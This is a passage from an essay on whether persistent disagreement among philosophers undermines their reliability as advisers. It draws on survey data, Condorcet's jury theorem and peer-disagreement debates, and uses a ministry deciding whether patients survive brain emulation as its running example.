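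AI has recently advanced the mathematical side of the comparison. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder says that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, which is part of Hilbert's eighth problem and concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026. The number of Hilbert's problems that are completely solved has not increased, because the eighth also includes the still unproven Goldbach conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

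Mathematicians quickly agreed that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis itself, and several independently written programs checked the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement historic but predicts an arduous path from there to "rigorous human understanding". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. Philosophers working on Russell's problems, by contrast, can explain in detail why someone might accept each answer, but they can't agree on which answer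 is right. A proof checker could confirm that a philosophical conclusion follows from its premises, but that would rarely end the dispute, because opponents usually reject a premise.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to philosophy. Hilbert deliberately chose mostly definite, specific problems, while philosophers had already disagreed about many of Russell's for centuries. A closer counterpart to "Are there universals?" would be "What is mathematics about?", and no theory of the foundations of mathematics got more than about a fifth of the answers in the 2020 survey. Even Hilbert's list has a similar case in its first problem, which asks whether there is an infinite size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove that there is, and mathematicians still disagree about whether this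 solves the problem.

Chalmers's answer to objections of this kind is that they reinforce the contrast between philosophical questions and others. That seems right, but it also makes the contrast weaker evidence about people. Russell did lasting work in mathematical logic, and he was no less intelligent when he worked on universals. Because Russell's book hardly touches ethics, the comparison also provides little evidence about value questions.

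### What philosophers have settled

Optimists mostly point to progress outside the big questions. Timothy Williamson has said that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and much more in 1964 than in 1924. David Chalmers agrees, but thinks that nearly all of this knowledge concerns smaller matters. Philosophers are especially good at ruling views out. They have also shown, in many cases, that anyone who holds one view must accept another.

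The most famous negative thesis is that knowledge is not just justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She believes with good reason that it is three o'clock, and she is right, but she doesn't seem to know it. Edmund Gettier published cases like this in 1963, and philosophers commonly treat the matter as closed. Yet when the 2020 survey asked for the correct analysis of knowledge, 24% of respondents chose justified true belief, although "other analysis" and "no analysis" were also options. Some of them may have meant justified true belief plus a further condition. Still, if so many respondents appear to reject philosophy's standard example of a settled question, some of its smaller results may have less support than people assume.

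Daniel Stoljar, as Keren reports in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, thinks that today's big questions usually differ from those of the past, and that there has been "considerable convergence on how to answer the earlier big questions". If so, surveys of current questions will miss much of what philosophers have solved.

Whether philosophy converges depends largely on how finely one divides its questions. Physics has seriously challenged the idea that an immaterial mind moves the body, although Chalmers notes that many of the idea's defenders have resisted. This counts as progress if it is treated as a separate question, but on the broader question of whether the mind is physical, 52% of respondents in 2020 said yes and 32% said no. Both descriptions are accurate, but Stoljar's finer division of questions offers the health ministry limited help. Whether a scanned patient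 survives is one of the new questions, and a good record on earlier ones gives reason to hope for an eventual answer but doesn't supply one now.

Philosophers also lose credit for questions that move to other fields. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy once researchers had better methods for answering their questions. Chalmers replies that one can measure convergence from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy, and that the new fields often left the largest questions unresolved. Psychologists, for instance, have not settled how the mind is related to the body.

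This reply works better for philosophy as a discipline than for human competence. Which university department an answer comes from doesn't matter to human competence, so every question that people answered after it left philosophy counts as evidence of that competence. But examples about value are hard to find. Chalmers suggests that philosophers may have reached consensus on some moral and political questions, such as whether all people are equal, but he thinks this reflects a broader change in society. That change may well be moral progress, but it is weaker evidence that philosophical argument produced the progress.

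### Whether progress needs agreement

Philosophers are less pessimistic about their field than the convergence data might suggest. The 2020 survey asked whether there is any philosophical progress, and 3.8% said none, 46.6% a little and 41.7% a lot. On whether there is any philosophical knowledge, 3.6% said none, 32.5% a little and 56.2% a lot. Keren uses the progress figures against Chalmers's claim that a pessimistic comparison with science would ring true to almost anyone deeply involved in philosophy. But the survey did not ask for a comparison, and someone can consistently think that there has been a lot of progress in philosophy and even more in physics. Respondents were also judging their own profession, which may have biased their answers.

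Several recent papers argue that a lack of agreement does not show a lack of progress. Keren argues that philosophy's primary goal, if it has one, is to understand philosophical problems, which is different from knowing the answers. A person can know from a reliable source that a claim is true and have little idea why it is true. If understanding is the goal, philosophers could make great progress on a problem while disagreeing about the answer as much as before. Many philosophers share Keren's view of the goal. In the survey, 56% of respondents endorsed understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% endorsed truth or knowledge, with some choosing both.

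Chalmers also accepts that understanding has grown, but he thinks making it the main goal means settling for less, since many people take up philosophy hoping for answers. The dispute over philosophy's real goal doesn't matter to the ministry. If an infallible source told ministers that patients survive emulation, they could approve the procedure without understanding why, much as a mathematician can now build on the Riemann hypothesis without being able to follow its proof.

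Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, attacks the value of agreement more directly, arguing that it matters only if it is a sign of truth. Smith works out when it would be using Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to people who judge a yes-or-no question independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. A large majority is therefore good evidence only if its members do better than chance on average.

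Smith thinks that philosophers are independent enough, because they read each other's arguments but make up their own minds. Their competence is more doubtful. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. Each group was more convinced by the study that fit its existing view. Later research suggests that intelligence does not reduce this tendency, and Smith argues that other disciplines limit its effects better than philosophy does. We therefore lack good reason to think that philosophers do better than chance on many questions, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right.

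This defends philosophy against the charge of failing to converge, but it makes philosophers' opinions much less useful to anyone who needs advice. If Smith is right, the fact that 75% of philosophers oppose capital punishment gives a government no reason, even a weak one, to think it impermissible. The conclusion also seems too strong. A lack of good reason to think that a group beats chance is not itself good reason to think it doesn't. The death penalty experiment shows that people are biased in weighing evidence, but not how often biased people end up wrong.

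In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (2022), Helton suggests that agreement could be a bad sign. Helton imagines two large, long-lived communities of philosophers. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the fundamental questions and argues over details. In the other, people defend every conceivable position, and no consensus lasts longer than a generation. Helton finds it obvious that the community that agrees has gone wrong somewhere, while the divided one might be ideal. Many philosophers, though not all, share this intuition. Helton concludes that either a philosophical community that converges is defective in some way, or our present methods are too crude to produce philosophical knowledge, however much work we do with them.

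The intuition is much weaker for some moral questions. A community that has agreed for centuries that slavery is wrong does not seem dogmatic, and most people would worry more about one that kept reopening the question. This is consistent with Helton's claim, because the claim covers only some areas of philosophy and most of the examples come from outside ethics. But if our methods are as crude as the second possibility implies, the ministry is in a worse position than Chalmers suggests, because waiting for philosophers to do more of the same work would be pointless.

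### Progress that would help a minister

Some kinds of philosophical progress can help people decide value questions even if philosophers never agree on the answers. Negative results, for example, can expose a bad reason before anyone acts on it. A minister might think that an emulation of a patient's brain must be the patient because it has the patient's memories. But a computer could run two emulations from the same scan, both with those memories, and they could not both be the patient. Memories alone are therefore not enough. This doesn't prove that emulation kills, since a defender of the psychological view can add that a person survives only if there is a single successor. The argument also gives the ministry a reason to forbid duplicates.

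Ministers can use conditional results to decide which evidence is worth collecting. For instance, the biological view implies that the patient is gone however accurate the emulation is, and people who reject that view can still accept the implication. The ministry would then know that better scanners could reassure patients who hold the psychological view but should make no difference to those who hold the biological one. It could explain this to patients before they consent.

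Better understanding helps in a similar way, by separating questions that are easy to confuse. A ministry that confused consciousness with survival might take a successful test for consciousness as proof of survival.

Progress by individual philosophers is much harder for outsiders to use. Chalmers allows that some people may have found the right answers to big questions, and may even know them, without persuading the rest. Philosophers as a group would still not know the answers, and neither would anyone who relied on the profession. If one group of metaphysicians has been right about personal identity for forty years, ministers would still have to identify that group, and its opponents are just as well qualified.

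## What disagreement implies about reliability

Disagreement limits how many philosophers can be right. When the answers to a question exclude one another, at most one is true, so the share of respondents who are right cannot exceed the share who chose the most popular answer. This limit holds regardless of why the respondents disagree or how able they are.

### How many philosophers can be right

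The table applies the ceiling to four questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey that bear on the health ministry's decision. For ethical theory and well-being, it uses the exclusive figures, which count respondents toward a theory only if they endorsed no other, because someone who endorses two rival theories has not chosen between them.

| Question | Share right if the most popular answer is true | Share right if the least popular listed answer is true |
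|---|---|---|
| Are there moral truths independent of what anyone thinks? | 62.1% | 26.1% |
| Which ethical theory is correct? | 25.0% | 19.7% |
| What makes a life go well? | 49.9% | 10.1% |
| Does a person survive mind uploading? | 54.2% | 27.5% |

Even if the most popular answer to each of the four questions is true, the average respondent got only 1.9 right. If the least popular answer to each is true, the average falls to 0.8.

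At most 25% of respondents can be right about all four, because nobody can manage that without being right about ethical theory. Reaching 25% would require every virtue ethicist to be right about the other three questions too. If people's answers to the four questions are statistically independent, the ceilings multiply:

0.621 × 0.250 × 0.499 × 0.542 ≈ 0.042

That is about 4%, though the real share could be higher or lower because philosophers' answers are often correlated. Still, a government that wants an adviser who is right about all four is looking for someone in a minority, probably a small one.

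The calculation assumes that each question has a true answer, that the survey listed it, and that mixed answers are wrong. Without the last assumption, the ceiling for ethical theory rises to 37.0%, the share who endorsed virtue ethics either alone or combined with another theory. But if the truth is itself a combination, only the 15% or so who combined theories and the few who wrote in "pluralism" can be right, and those who combined theories did not all choose the same ones.

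Philosophers do worse if the true answer was missing from the list. Everyone who chose a listed answer was wrong, so on uploading, for example, at most the 18% who answered "other" were right. Denying that there is a true answer still implies that many philosophers are wrong. For example, if no ethical theory is true because there are no moral truths, then the 62.1% who are moral realists are mistaken.

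A better objection is that the survey's short labels can make compatible views look opposed, so people on opposite sides may both be right. But the labels also hide errors. If consequentialism is true, two consequentialists who disagree about which consequences matter both count as right, even though at least one of them is wrong.

If only a small share of philosophers can be right about a question, that does not by itself show that they lack skill, because some questions are harder to guess than others. Among respondents who took a side on moral realism, at most 70% can be right, compared with 50% if they had guessed at random. Among those who endorsed exactly one ethical theory, at most 38% can be right, compared with 33% for random guessing. So philosophers may do much better than chance on metaethics, but they can't on ethical theory.

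Someone who rejected all three ethical theories would be more accurate than the average philosopher. If exactly one theory is true, this person is right about two of the three. A philosopher who accepts one theory and rejects the others is right about either all three or just one. If no more than 38% of philosophers pick the true theory, their average accuracy is at most 59%. Rejecting every theory is an easy way to be accurate, but it would be useless to a minister who has to decide what to do.

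The ceiling also limits how often philosophers' answers are right, not how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Many respondents only leaned toward the view they endorsed. A philosopher who gives deontology a 40% chance of being true, and each rival a lower one, should expect to be right about as often as the 38% ceiling allows.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Individuals who are often wrong can still form a group that is almost always right, according to the jury theorem that Smith applies to philosophers. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. Its standard modern form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that each member has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than one half, and that whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.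 The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

For three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so the probability is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.55 this is 57.5%, slightly better than one voter. With 1,001 voters it is about 99.9%, because each vote is like a toss of a slightly biased coin, and over a thousand tosses the favored side nearly always comes up more often.

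When voters do worse than chance, majorities are wrong as dependably as they are right when voters do better, and an observer can't tell from the split which is the case. Philosophers divided roughly 70 to 30 on moral realism, once "other" answers are set aside. Independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would typically produce that split with the majority correct, but independent voters who are each right 30% of the time would produce it equally often with the majority wrong. A bigger majority doesn't help, because 90 to 10 fits both 90% and 10% accuracy. An observer who trusts the majority needs some other reason to think that philosophers do better than chance on this sort of question, and Smith doubts that they do.

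Philosophers are also not independent in the way the theorem requires. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their votes can still be correlated because of common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. If those mislead one voter, they probably mislead others too. Writing about voting and democracy, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated".

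Shared training is an obvious common cause of philosophers' views. In the 2020 survey, two-thirds of the respondents who named a country for their doctorate named the United States. Brennan suggests that a graduate student in ethics is more likely to become a follower of Kant at Harvard than at the Australian National University. In an extreme case, the 1,001 philosophers would belong to 11 schools of 91 members each, and everyone in a school would vote the same way. If each school had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 63% of the time, because there would effectively be only 11 votes. Actual schools are much less uniform, so philosophers' votes are presumably neither this dependent on one another nor fully independent.

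All philosophers share some training, and adding more voters doesn't correct the errors that this training causes. Suppose that it points toward the truth on two questions out of three, where each philosopher has a 65% chance of being right, and away from the truth on the third, where each has a 35% chance. Philosophers are still right 55% of the time on average. But a majority of 1,001 is right only about 67% of the time, because it gets nearly every helpful question right and nearly every misleading one wrong. A million philosophers would do no better. Under more realistic premises like these, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that large groups make mistakes but still do better than small ones.

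The 54% of philosophers who called uploading death give the ministry some evidence that it is, if philosophers' common training helps more often than it misleads on such questions. But their answers are much weaker evidence than 551 independent judgments would be, and the same lack of independence weakens the evidence from the 279 dissenters.

### Brennan's agnostic

Brennan's argument against taking up philosophy is aimed only at people who have no philosophical views yet, and it allows that philosophers may be justified in keeping theirs. Seipel, in *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, separates its premises, which are roughly these:

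1. Philosophers who are equally able and well informed disagree widely.
2. The more they disagree, the less likely it is that doing philosophy will lead a newcomer to the truth.
3. Someone who wants true beliefs and equally wants to avoid false ones should use a method only if it is more likely than not to give a true answer.

The 50% threshold follows from the agnostic's two goals. If a true belief is worth 1, a false one −1 and having no opinion 0, then a belief with probability *p* of being true is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds one half. In Brennan's example, a tenth of the profession supports each of ten theories of mind, so a newcomer who ends up accepting one of them has about a 10% chance of being right. Brennan compares newcomers to thousands of people who want to go to São Paulo and board random flights out of Dallas. A few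 hundred get there. Unlike the travelers, however, philosophers don't find out whether they have ended up in the right place.

The argument is strong against detailed theories but much weaker against broad answers. Brennan lets the agnostic assume that her chance of adopting a view, and perhaps also the view's chance of being true, matches its share of support. Under both assumptions, if one side of a yes-or-no question has share *s*, her chance of being right is *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which is never less than one half. On moral realism it is 58%, so studying the question passes Brennan's test. She would do better still to adopt the majority view without studying, since it has a 70% chance of being true on the same assumption. But that assumption already treats philosophers' votes as some evidence, which Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to do.

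Seipel objects to the third premise. In 1972 Peter Singer argued that because we have a duty to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, we also have a duty to give far more to famine victims than most people do. Critics replied that Singer's principle demands too much, and the two sides share too few values to settle the matter. Thomas Aquinas reached a similar conclusion about the poor, but from premises about God's purposes that other medieval Christians already accepted. Seipel infers that we can't expect any method to produce agreement among people with very different starting assumptions, so a lack of agreement does not show that the method is bad.

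This is a good defense of philosophers' methods, but it does little to reassure the agnostic, since her chance of landing in São Paulo is the same no matter who is to blame for the routes. It matters more to people who already have commitments. For example, a ministry legally required to respect patients' consent already has some premises, and philosophical argument might reliably lead it from those premises to a rule about emulation. Whether the rule was right would then depend on the premises.

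The blog post *Unreliable Philosophy* (2012) asks whether there is any better alternative to doing philosophy as well as one can. Brennan's agnostic has the alternative of holding no opinion. The ministry has to choose, so the 50% threshold does not apply to it, and it should use whichever available method is most likely to be right. Brennan grants that philosophers might be twice as likely as other people to have true answers. If the chance only rose from 10% to 20%, the agnostic would still not be justified in taking up philosophy, but ministers would have an excellent reason to take philosophical advice.

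### When equals disagree

A more ambitious argument, aimed at philosophers themselves, relies on conciliationism. This is the view that people should become less confident in a belief when they learn that an epistemic peer disagrees. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and able as oneself on the question.

Kornblith, in *Belief in the Face of Controversy*, uses two everyday cases to make the view attractive. In one from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill and get different amounts. In another from Richard Feldman, two people with equally good eyesight look out at a college quad, and only one sees somebody standing there. In both cases, it would be unreasonable for either person to conclude that the other made the mistake. They should suspend judgment until they have checked.

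Simple probability supports this. Suppose each person looking at the quad is right 99% of the time, independently of the other. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.99 × 0.01, and the chance of the reverse is the same. If they disagree, each therefore has a 50% chance of being right, however good their eyes are.

According to the argument, a philosopher who finds that peers disagree should suspend judgment unless there is some independent reason to think the peers have made the mistake. On contested questions, the opponents are usually peers and there is no such reason, so the argument concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment on those questions. *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen 2011) explains that conciliatory views depend partly on this independence requirement, which means that people must assess their opponents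 without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed matter. Otherwise, anyone could assume they were right and conclude from the disagreement that the peer was unreliable.

Kornblith applies this to the debate over whether people must have access to what justifies their beliefs. Kornblith has argued for years that they need not, but admits that opponents are just as clever and have thought about the question just as long. Rechecking the arguments won't help, because both sides have already gone over them with great care. Asking a third person won't help either, because many other philosophers are already on each side.

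How often people disagree also matters. People who are right about what they see on the quad 99% of the time will disagree only about 2% of the time, so an occasional dispute gives them no reason to distrust their eyes. Two randomly chosen philosophers who took a side on moral realism would disagree about 42% of the time. If philosophers are independent and equally accurate, that rate implies that each is right either 70% or 30% of the time.

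Thomas Kelly replies that the evidence in philosophy consists of the arguments, so once these have been considered, disagreement adds nothing. Kornblith answers that in the restaurant nobody has offered any reasons, yet the disagreement plainly matters, because each friend knows that the other is reliable. It is hard to see why learning the other person's reasons should make that reliability irrelevant. A philosopher who finds an argument convincing relies on an ability to judge complicated arguments, and the peer who finds it unconvincing has the same ability. Kornblith seems right about this. Kelly's advice to focus on the arguments is good for finding new ones, but how confident to be now is a different question.

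In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg draws the most sweeping conclusion, that beliefs about questions in systematic dispute are neither justified nor knowledge. A peer disagreement is systematic, in Goldberg's sense, if it is part of a much wider dispute, has a substantial following on at least two sides, and has persisted while both sides kept answering objections. Goldberg argues that everyone who holds a view in such a disagreement has a "defeater" for it, a consideration that takes away its justification, and that a belief with an undefeated defeater is neither justified nor knowledge. The dispute about emulation is probably systematic in this sense, because it belongs to the much older dispute about personal identity.

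Goldberg thinks philosophers can keep arguing for a view without believing it. They can instead treat it as defensible or speculate that it is true. Many survey respondents who merely "leaned toward" an answer may already have an attitude like this.

### Knowledge despite disagreement

One reply to the conciliationist is that individuals can know an answer even when the profession as a whole does not. Chalmers defends this possibility in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, saying that no number of peers denying the existence of consciousness would undermine his knowledge that he is conscious. The example is unusually favorable, since it is hard to think of anything more evident to a person than being conscious, and nobody has that kind of access to whether a scanned patient survives.

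Permissivism, the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, offers philosophers another way to keep their opinions. In the 2020 survey, 70.2% of respondents accepted it and 19.4% rejected it. Brennan summarizes one explanation, from Nicholas Rescher, of how it could be true. Philosophers weigh intellectual values differently, so someone who cares most about plausibility may accept one theory while someone who cares most about systematicity accepts another, and neither makes a mistake in reasoning.

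Permissivism may clear philosophers of irrationality, but it doesn't make them more accurate. If two people reason flawlessly to incompatible conclusions, at least one of them still has a false belief. Brennan makes this point on behalf of the agnostic, who wants truth and finds justified belief a poor substitute. The ministry should agree with her, because a policy based on a false belief about survival kills as many patients whether the belief was rational or careless.

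Other critics challenge the step from disagreement to skepticism. In *Reliabilism in Philosophy* (2009), Goldberg presented a puzzle made up of three claims that each look defensible but cannot all be true: justified beliefs must come from a reliable process, beliefs on contested philosophical matters do not come from one, and some of those beliefs are justified anyway. Lo Guercio, in *A puzzle for philosophers*, replies that Goldberg's case for unreliability is either unsound or too limited in scope to trouble philosophers much. The ceilings differ widely from question to question, which gives some support to the objection about scope.

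*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) argues that conciliationism does not lead to an implausible moral skepticism. One reason is that the deeper a moral disagreement gets, the harder it is to tell whether the other person is a peer. The friends in the restaurant know that they are equally good at arithmetic because they have agreed on countless other sums. We have no such record with someone who disagrees with us about nearly every moral question, so we may have no neutral grounds for regarding that person as a peer. But we would have no neutral grounds for regarding them as worse than us, either. The argument also does not cover most disputes between professional philosophers, who usually agree on a great deal. A philosopher's opponents on personal identity are often allies on free will, which makes it hard to dismiss them as poor reasoners.

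### Arguments that do not persuade

Peter van Inwagen, whose remarks on disagreement inspired Chalmers's thesis about convergence, judges philosophical arguments by an imaginary debate. An argument succeeds if it would convince an audience of ideal reasoners with no opinion on the question, even after an ideal opponent has answered every point. Van Inwagen holds that no philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion has succeeded, and he cites the persistent disagreement of able philosophers as evidence.

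In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers considers the natural reply that real philosophers are far from ideal, so their failure to be convinced shows little about what an ideal audience would think. Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly have also pursued this objection. The objection is fair, but it protects philosophical arguments by relying on a test that nobody can carry out. Chalmers also considers a more realistic standard, on which an argument succeeds if it would persuade every competent person who starts without an opinion. He thinks that few arguments for positive philosophical conclusions meet even this standard.

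However, in a passage that Brennan quotes, van Inwagen insists that a person can be justified in accepting a philosophical claim that equally qualified philosophers reject, so he is not a skeptic about philosophical belief. Someone can think that every philosophical argument fails his test and still hold philosophical beliefs.

Most ministers will have no firm opinion about emulation, which makes them similar to the uncommitted audience in van Inwagen's debate. Chalmers notes that an argument can move such listeners even when committed opponents easily deny one of its premises. A minister who hears only the case for survival may therefore find it convincing, and might have found the opposite case just as convincing. Van Inwagen's debate suggests that it would be sensible to have a capable opponent present.

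### The charge of self-defeat

Conciliationism and skepticism about philosophy are themselves contested philosophical views, so if we should give up such views, it seems that we should give up these too. Christensen gave a lecture titled *Why You Should Not Believe The Conclusion of This Talk*, which argued that many philosophers should be far less confident and noted that various smart, honest philosophers seem to disagree. In an interview with *3:16 AM*, he said that he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, though he suspects that he is still a bit more confident than it allows. Goldberg concedes "an air of self-defeatingness" in a footnote and does not try to remove it.

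A skeptic can respond by making an exception for the philosophy that the skeptical argument relies on. Brennan suggests that philosophical methods may work on just enough questions to support the argument, which needs some probability, an account of reliability and the notion of a peer. In *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat*, Grundmann (2019) considers a similar retreat, to the view that most philosophical beliefs are unjustified but beliefs in the most basic principles about knowledge and evidence are not, and concludes that the skeptic's position is still self-defeating. The exception looks convenient, because epistemologists disagree about conciliationism much as moral philosophers disagree about consequentialism.

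Even if the charge succeeds, philosophers cannot simply go back to their old confidence. Suppose a metaphysician would be 90% sure that emulation kills if she could ignore her opponents, and 50% sure if conciliationism is true. If she thinks conciliationism has an even chance of being true, averaging the two figures leaves her about 70% sure, 20 points lower than if she could ignore her opponents.

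The charge of self-defeat does not affect the ceiling on accuracy, because the ceiling does not depend on conciliationism. If 54% of respondents say "death" and 28% say "survival", a large number of them are wrong, whatever one thinks about epistemic peers. Self-defeat is a problem for claims about what philosophers may rationally believe, but the ministry's main concern is how often they are right.

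### Relying on a philosopher's word

Philosophers are reluctant to accept philosophical claims on trust. There is nothing wrong with asking an expert for the atomic number of gold, but many think there is something wrong with emailing a professor to settle whether God exists or whether stealing from the rich is permissible. According to *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (2025), Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge in the humanities concerns the firsthand insight people gain by working things out for themselves, which he contrasts with deference. Firsthand insight may be the right ideal for someone who studies philosophy for its own sake, but a patient in the scanner cares more about whether the minister's answer is true than about whether the minister worked it out personally.

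Lewis Ross of the London School of Economics defends a limited form of trust among philosophers in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 2026). Philosophers now divide their labor much as scientists do, writing thousands of papers on narrow questions, yet they are skeptical about relying on one another's results. Ross agrees that they should not settle a big question by deferring to a colleague, because the choice of colleague would be arbitrary and another would have given a different answer. But philosophers who share the assumptions and methods of a research program can reasonably rely on each other within it. For example, someone who evaluates policies by their effects on everyone's welfare can trust a like-minded colleague's analysis of a health care intervention.

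Ross also thinks that a research community could know the answer to a big question while the rest of the profession disagrees. A child who happens to go to a school that teaches science can learn science, even if a school across the road teaches creationism. Similarly, a philosopher who is lucky enough to join a community with sound methods and true conclusions may gain knowledge from it. Ross accepts that, on this view, most philosophers are probably in the wrong community.

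Ministers are outside all of these communities, so this defense of trust helps them only after they have chosen an approach. If the government has adopted the psychological view of personal identity, it can ask that view's defenders whether a month's gap between scanning and emulation would matter. But it cannot use their word as a reason to adopt the view, because defenders of the biological view would advise against it just as sincerely.

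In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman described this problem, in which a novice must choose between two disagreeing experts. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their past records, and their interests and biases. Most of these give little help in the emulation case. Ministers can see who debates better, but a quick reply may only show practice. The number of supporters on each side is weak evidence if their opinions aren't independent. Credentials don't help because both sides have excellent ones. Looking for bias is more useful, and a ministry should ask whether a philosopher who favors emulation is being paid by the company that makes the scanner.

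In other fields, track records are the best evidence of an expert's reliability. Someone who knows no astronomy can check whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer said it would. No similar test exists for claims about whether a person would survive being emulated, because an accurate emulation will report having survived whether or not the person did.

On Goldberg's account, a philosopher can sincerely defend a view without believing it. This doesn't mislead colleagues, who know how the practice works, but it may mislead an outsider such as a government minister. If a professor testifies that patients survive emulation, the minister should ask whether the professor would undergo it, and at what odds.

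Agreement between rival camps deserves more trust than agreement within one, because people with different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. Philosophers who disagree about whether a patient survives emulation could presumably agree that a copy with the patient's memories would sincerely claim to be the patient. If they all told the ministry not to treat such claims as proof of survival, ministers would have good reason to trust them.

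## Why philosophers go on disagreeing

Philosophers' disagreement could mean that they are bad at answering philosophical questions, or that the questions left for them to answer would divide anyone. Similarly, a hospital where many patients die may have bad doctors or very sick patients, and the death rate alone doesn't show which. Disagreement counts against philosophers' competence only to the extent that incompetent people would be more likely to disagree than competent ones.

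### How far disagreement should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that philosophers are competent or incompetent at their big questions. Incompetent philosophers would disagree with a probability of 0.95. The figure is slightly below 1 because people can all make the same mistake. Competent philosophers would disagree with a probability of 0.8, because they are working on the hardest questions that remain. The probability that philosophers are incompetent, given that they disagree, is then

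(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

Learning about the disagreement has raised the probability this person assigns to incompetence from 50% to 54%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at 23%. If competent people usually settled such questions, and had only a 0.2 probability of disagreeing, the same evidence would raise the probability of incompetence from 50% to 83%.

A long list of philosophical disagreements may be little stronger as evidence of incompetence than a short one, because the disagreements may have a common cause. If philosophy consists of whatever nobody has managed to settle, we should expect philosophers to disagree about all of its big questions, and an eighth disagreement adds little evidence to the first seven. If each disagreement counted separately, eight of them would raise the probability of incompetence from 50% to about 80%, but a common cause would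 make the increase smaller.

So the argument against philosophers depends mostly on why competent people might go on disagreeing, and how often they would.

### Premises that opponents can reject

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers starts with what he calls premise deniability, the fact that opponents can reject a premise of most philosophical arguments at little cost. The trolley cases provide an example. Consider three claims:

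1. It is permissible to divert the trolley, killing one person to save five.
2. It is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, killing one person to save five.
3. If killing one to save five is permissible in either case, it is permissible in both.

Three claims about the trolley cases cannot all be true: diverting the trolley is permissible, pushing the man is wrong, and the two cases are morally alike. Any two of them therefore form a valid argument against the third. A consequentialist accepts that diverting is permissible and that the cases are alike, and concludes that pushing is permissible too. Many deontologists accept that diverting is permissible and pushing is wrong, and conclude that the cases differ, because pushing the man uses him as a tool, while the death on the side track is a side effect. A strict opponent of killing accepts that pushing is wrong and that the cases are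 alike, and concludes that diverting is also wrong. Each position rejects a different claim, so its defenders can answer each opposing argument by denying one of its premises.

None of these responses has consequences bad enough to rule it out. The consequentialist has to approve of pushing a stranger to his death, but can add that people should be brought up to find this unthinkable, since those who find it easy will usually do harm. The deontologist has to deal with a case devised by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which the side track loops back toward the five, and only the one man's body would stop the trolley from reaching them. Diverting the trolley then also uses him as a means, yet many people still think it is permissible. Some deontologists revise their principle to allow it, and others say it is wrong. Thomson eventually decided that a bystander may not divert the trolley even in the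 original case.

Chalmers says that philosophical arguments typically lead to "sophisticated disagreement", in which philosophers replace crude versions of a theory with better ones that avoid the objections. When he informally asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, most of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. One was that utilitarianism would require killing a healthy person to give their organs to five patients. This counts against simple versions of utilitarianism, but the version on which people should be raised with firm prohibitions has survived.

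Scientists could also protect a favorite theory from any evidence by changing their other assumptions, but in practice their colleagues reject the patched-up theory as untenable. Chalmers considers whether philosophers have lower standards, but thinks it more likely that the kinds of inference scientists rely on give weaker support to philosophical conclusions. Unlike low standards, which would be a fault in philosophers, weak support would be a problem for anyone who took up the questions.

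The three parties to the trolley dispute reason equally well from their premises. If the question has an answer, at least two of them have accepted a false premise and cannot see that it is false. Premise deniability therefore explains why arguments fail to end disputes, but not why people find different premises plausible. Chalmers thinks a full explanation would describe both what is distinctive about philosophical questions and what makes human minds or institutions poorly suited to them. He considers seven explanations and thinks all of them may be partly right.

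### Explanations that mostly excuse philosophers

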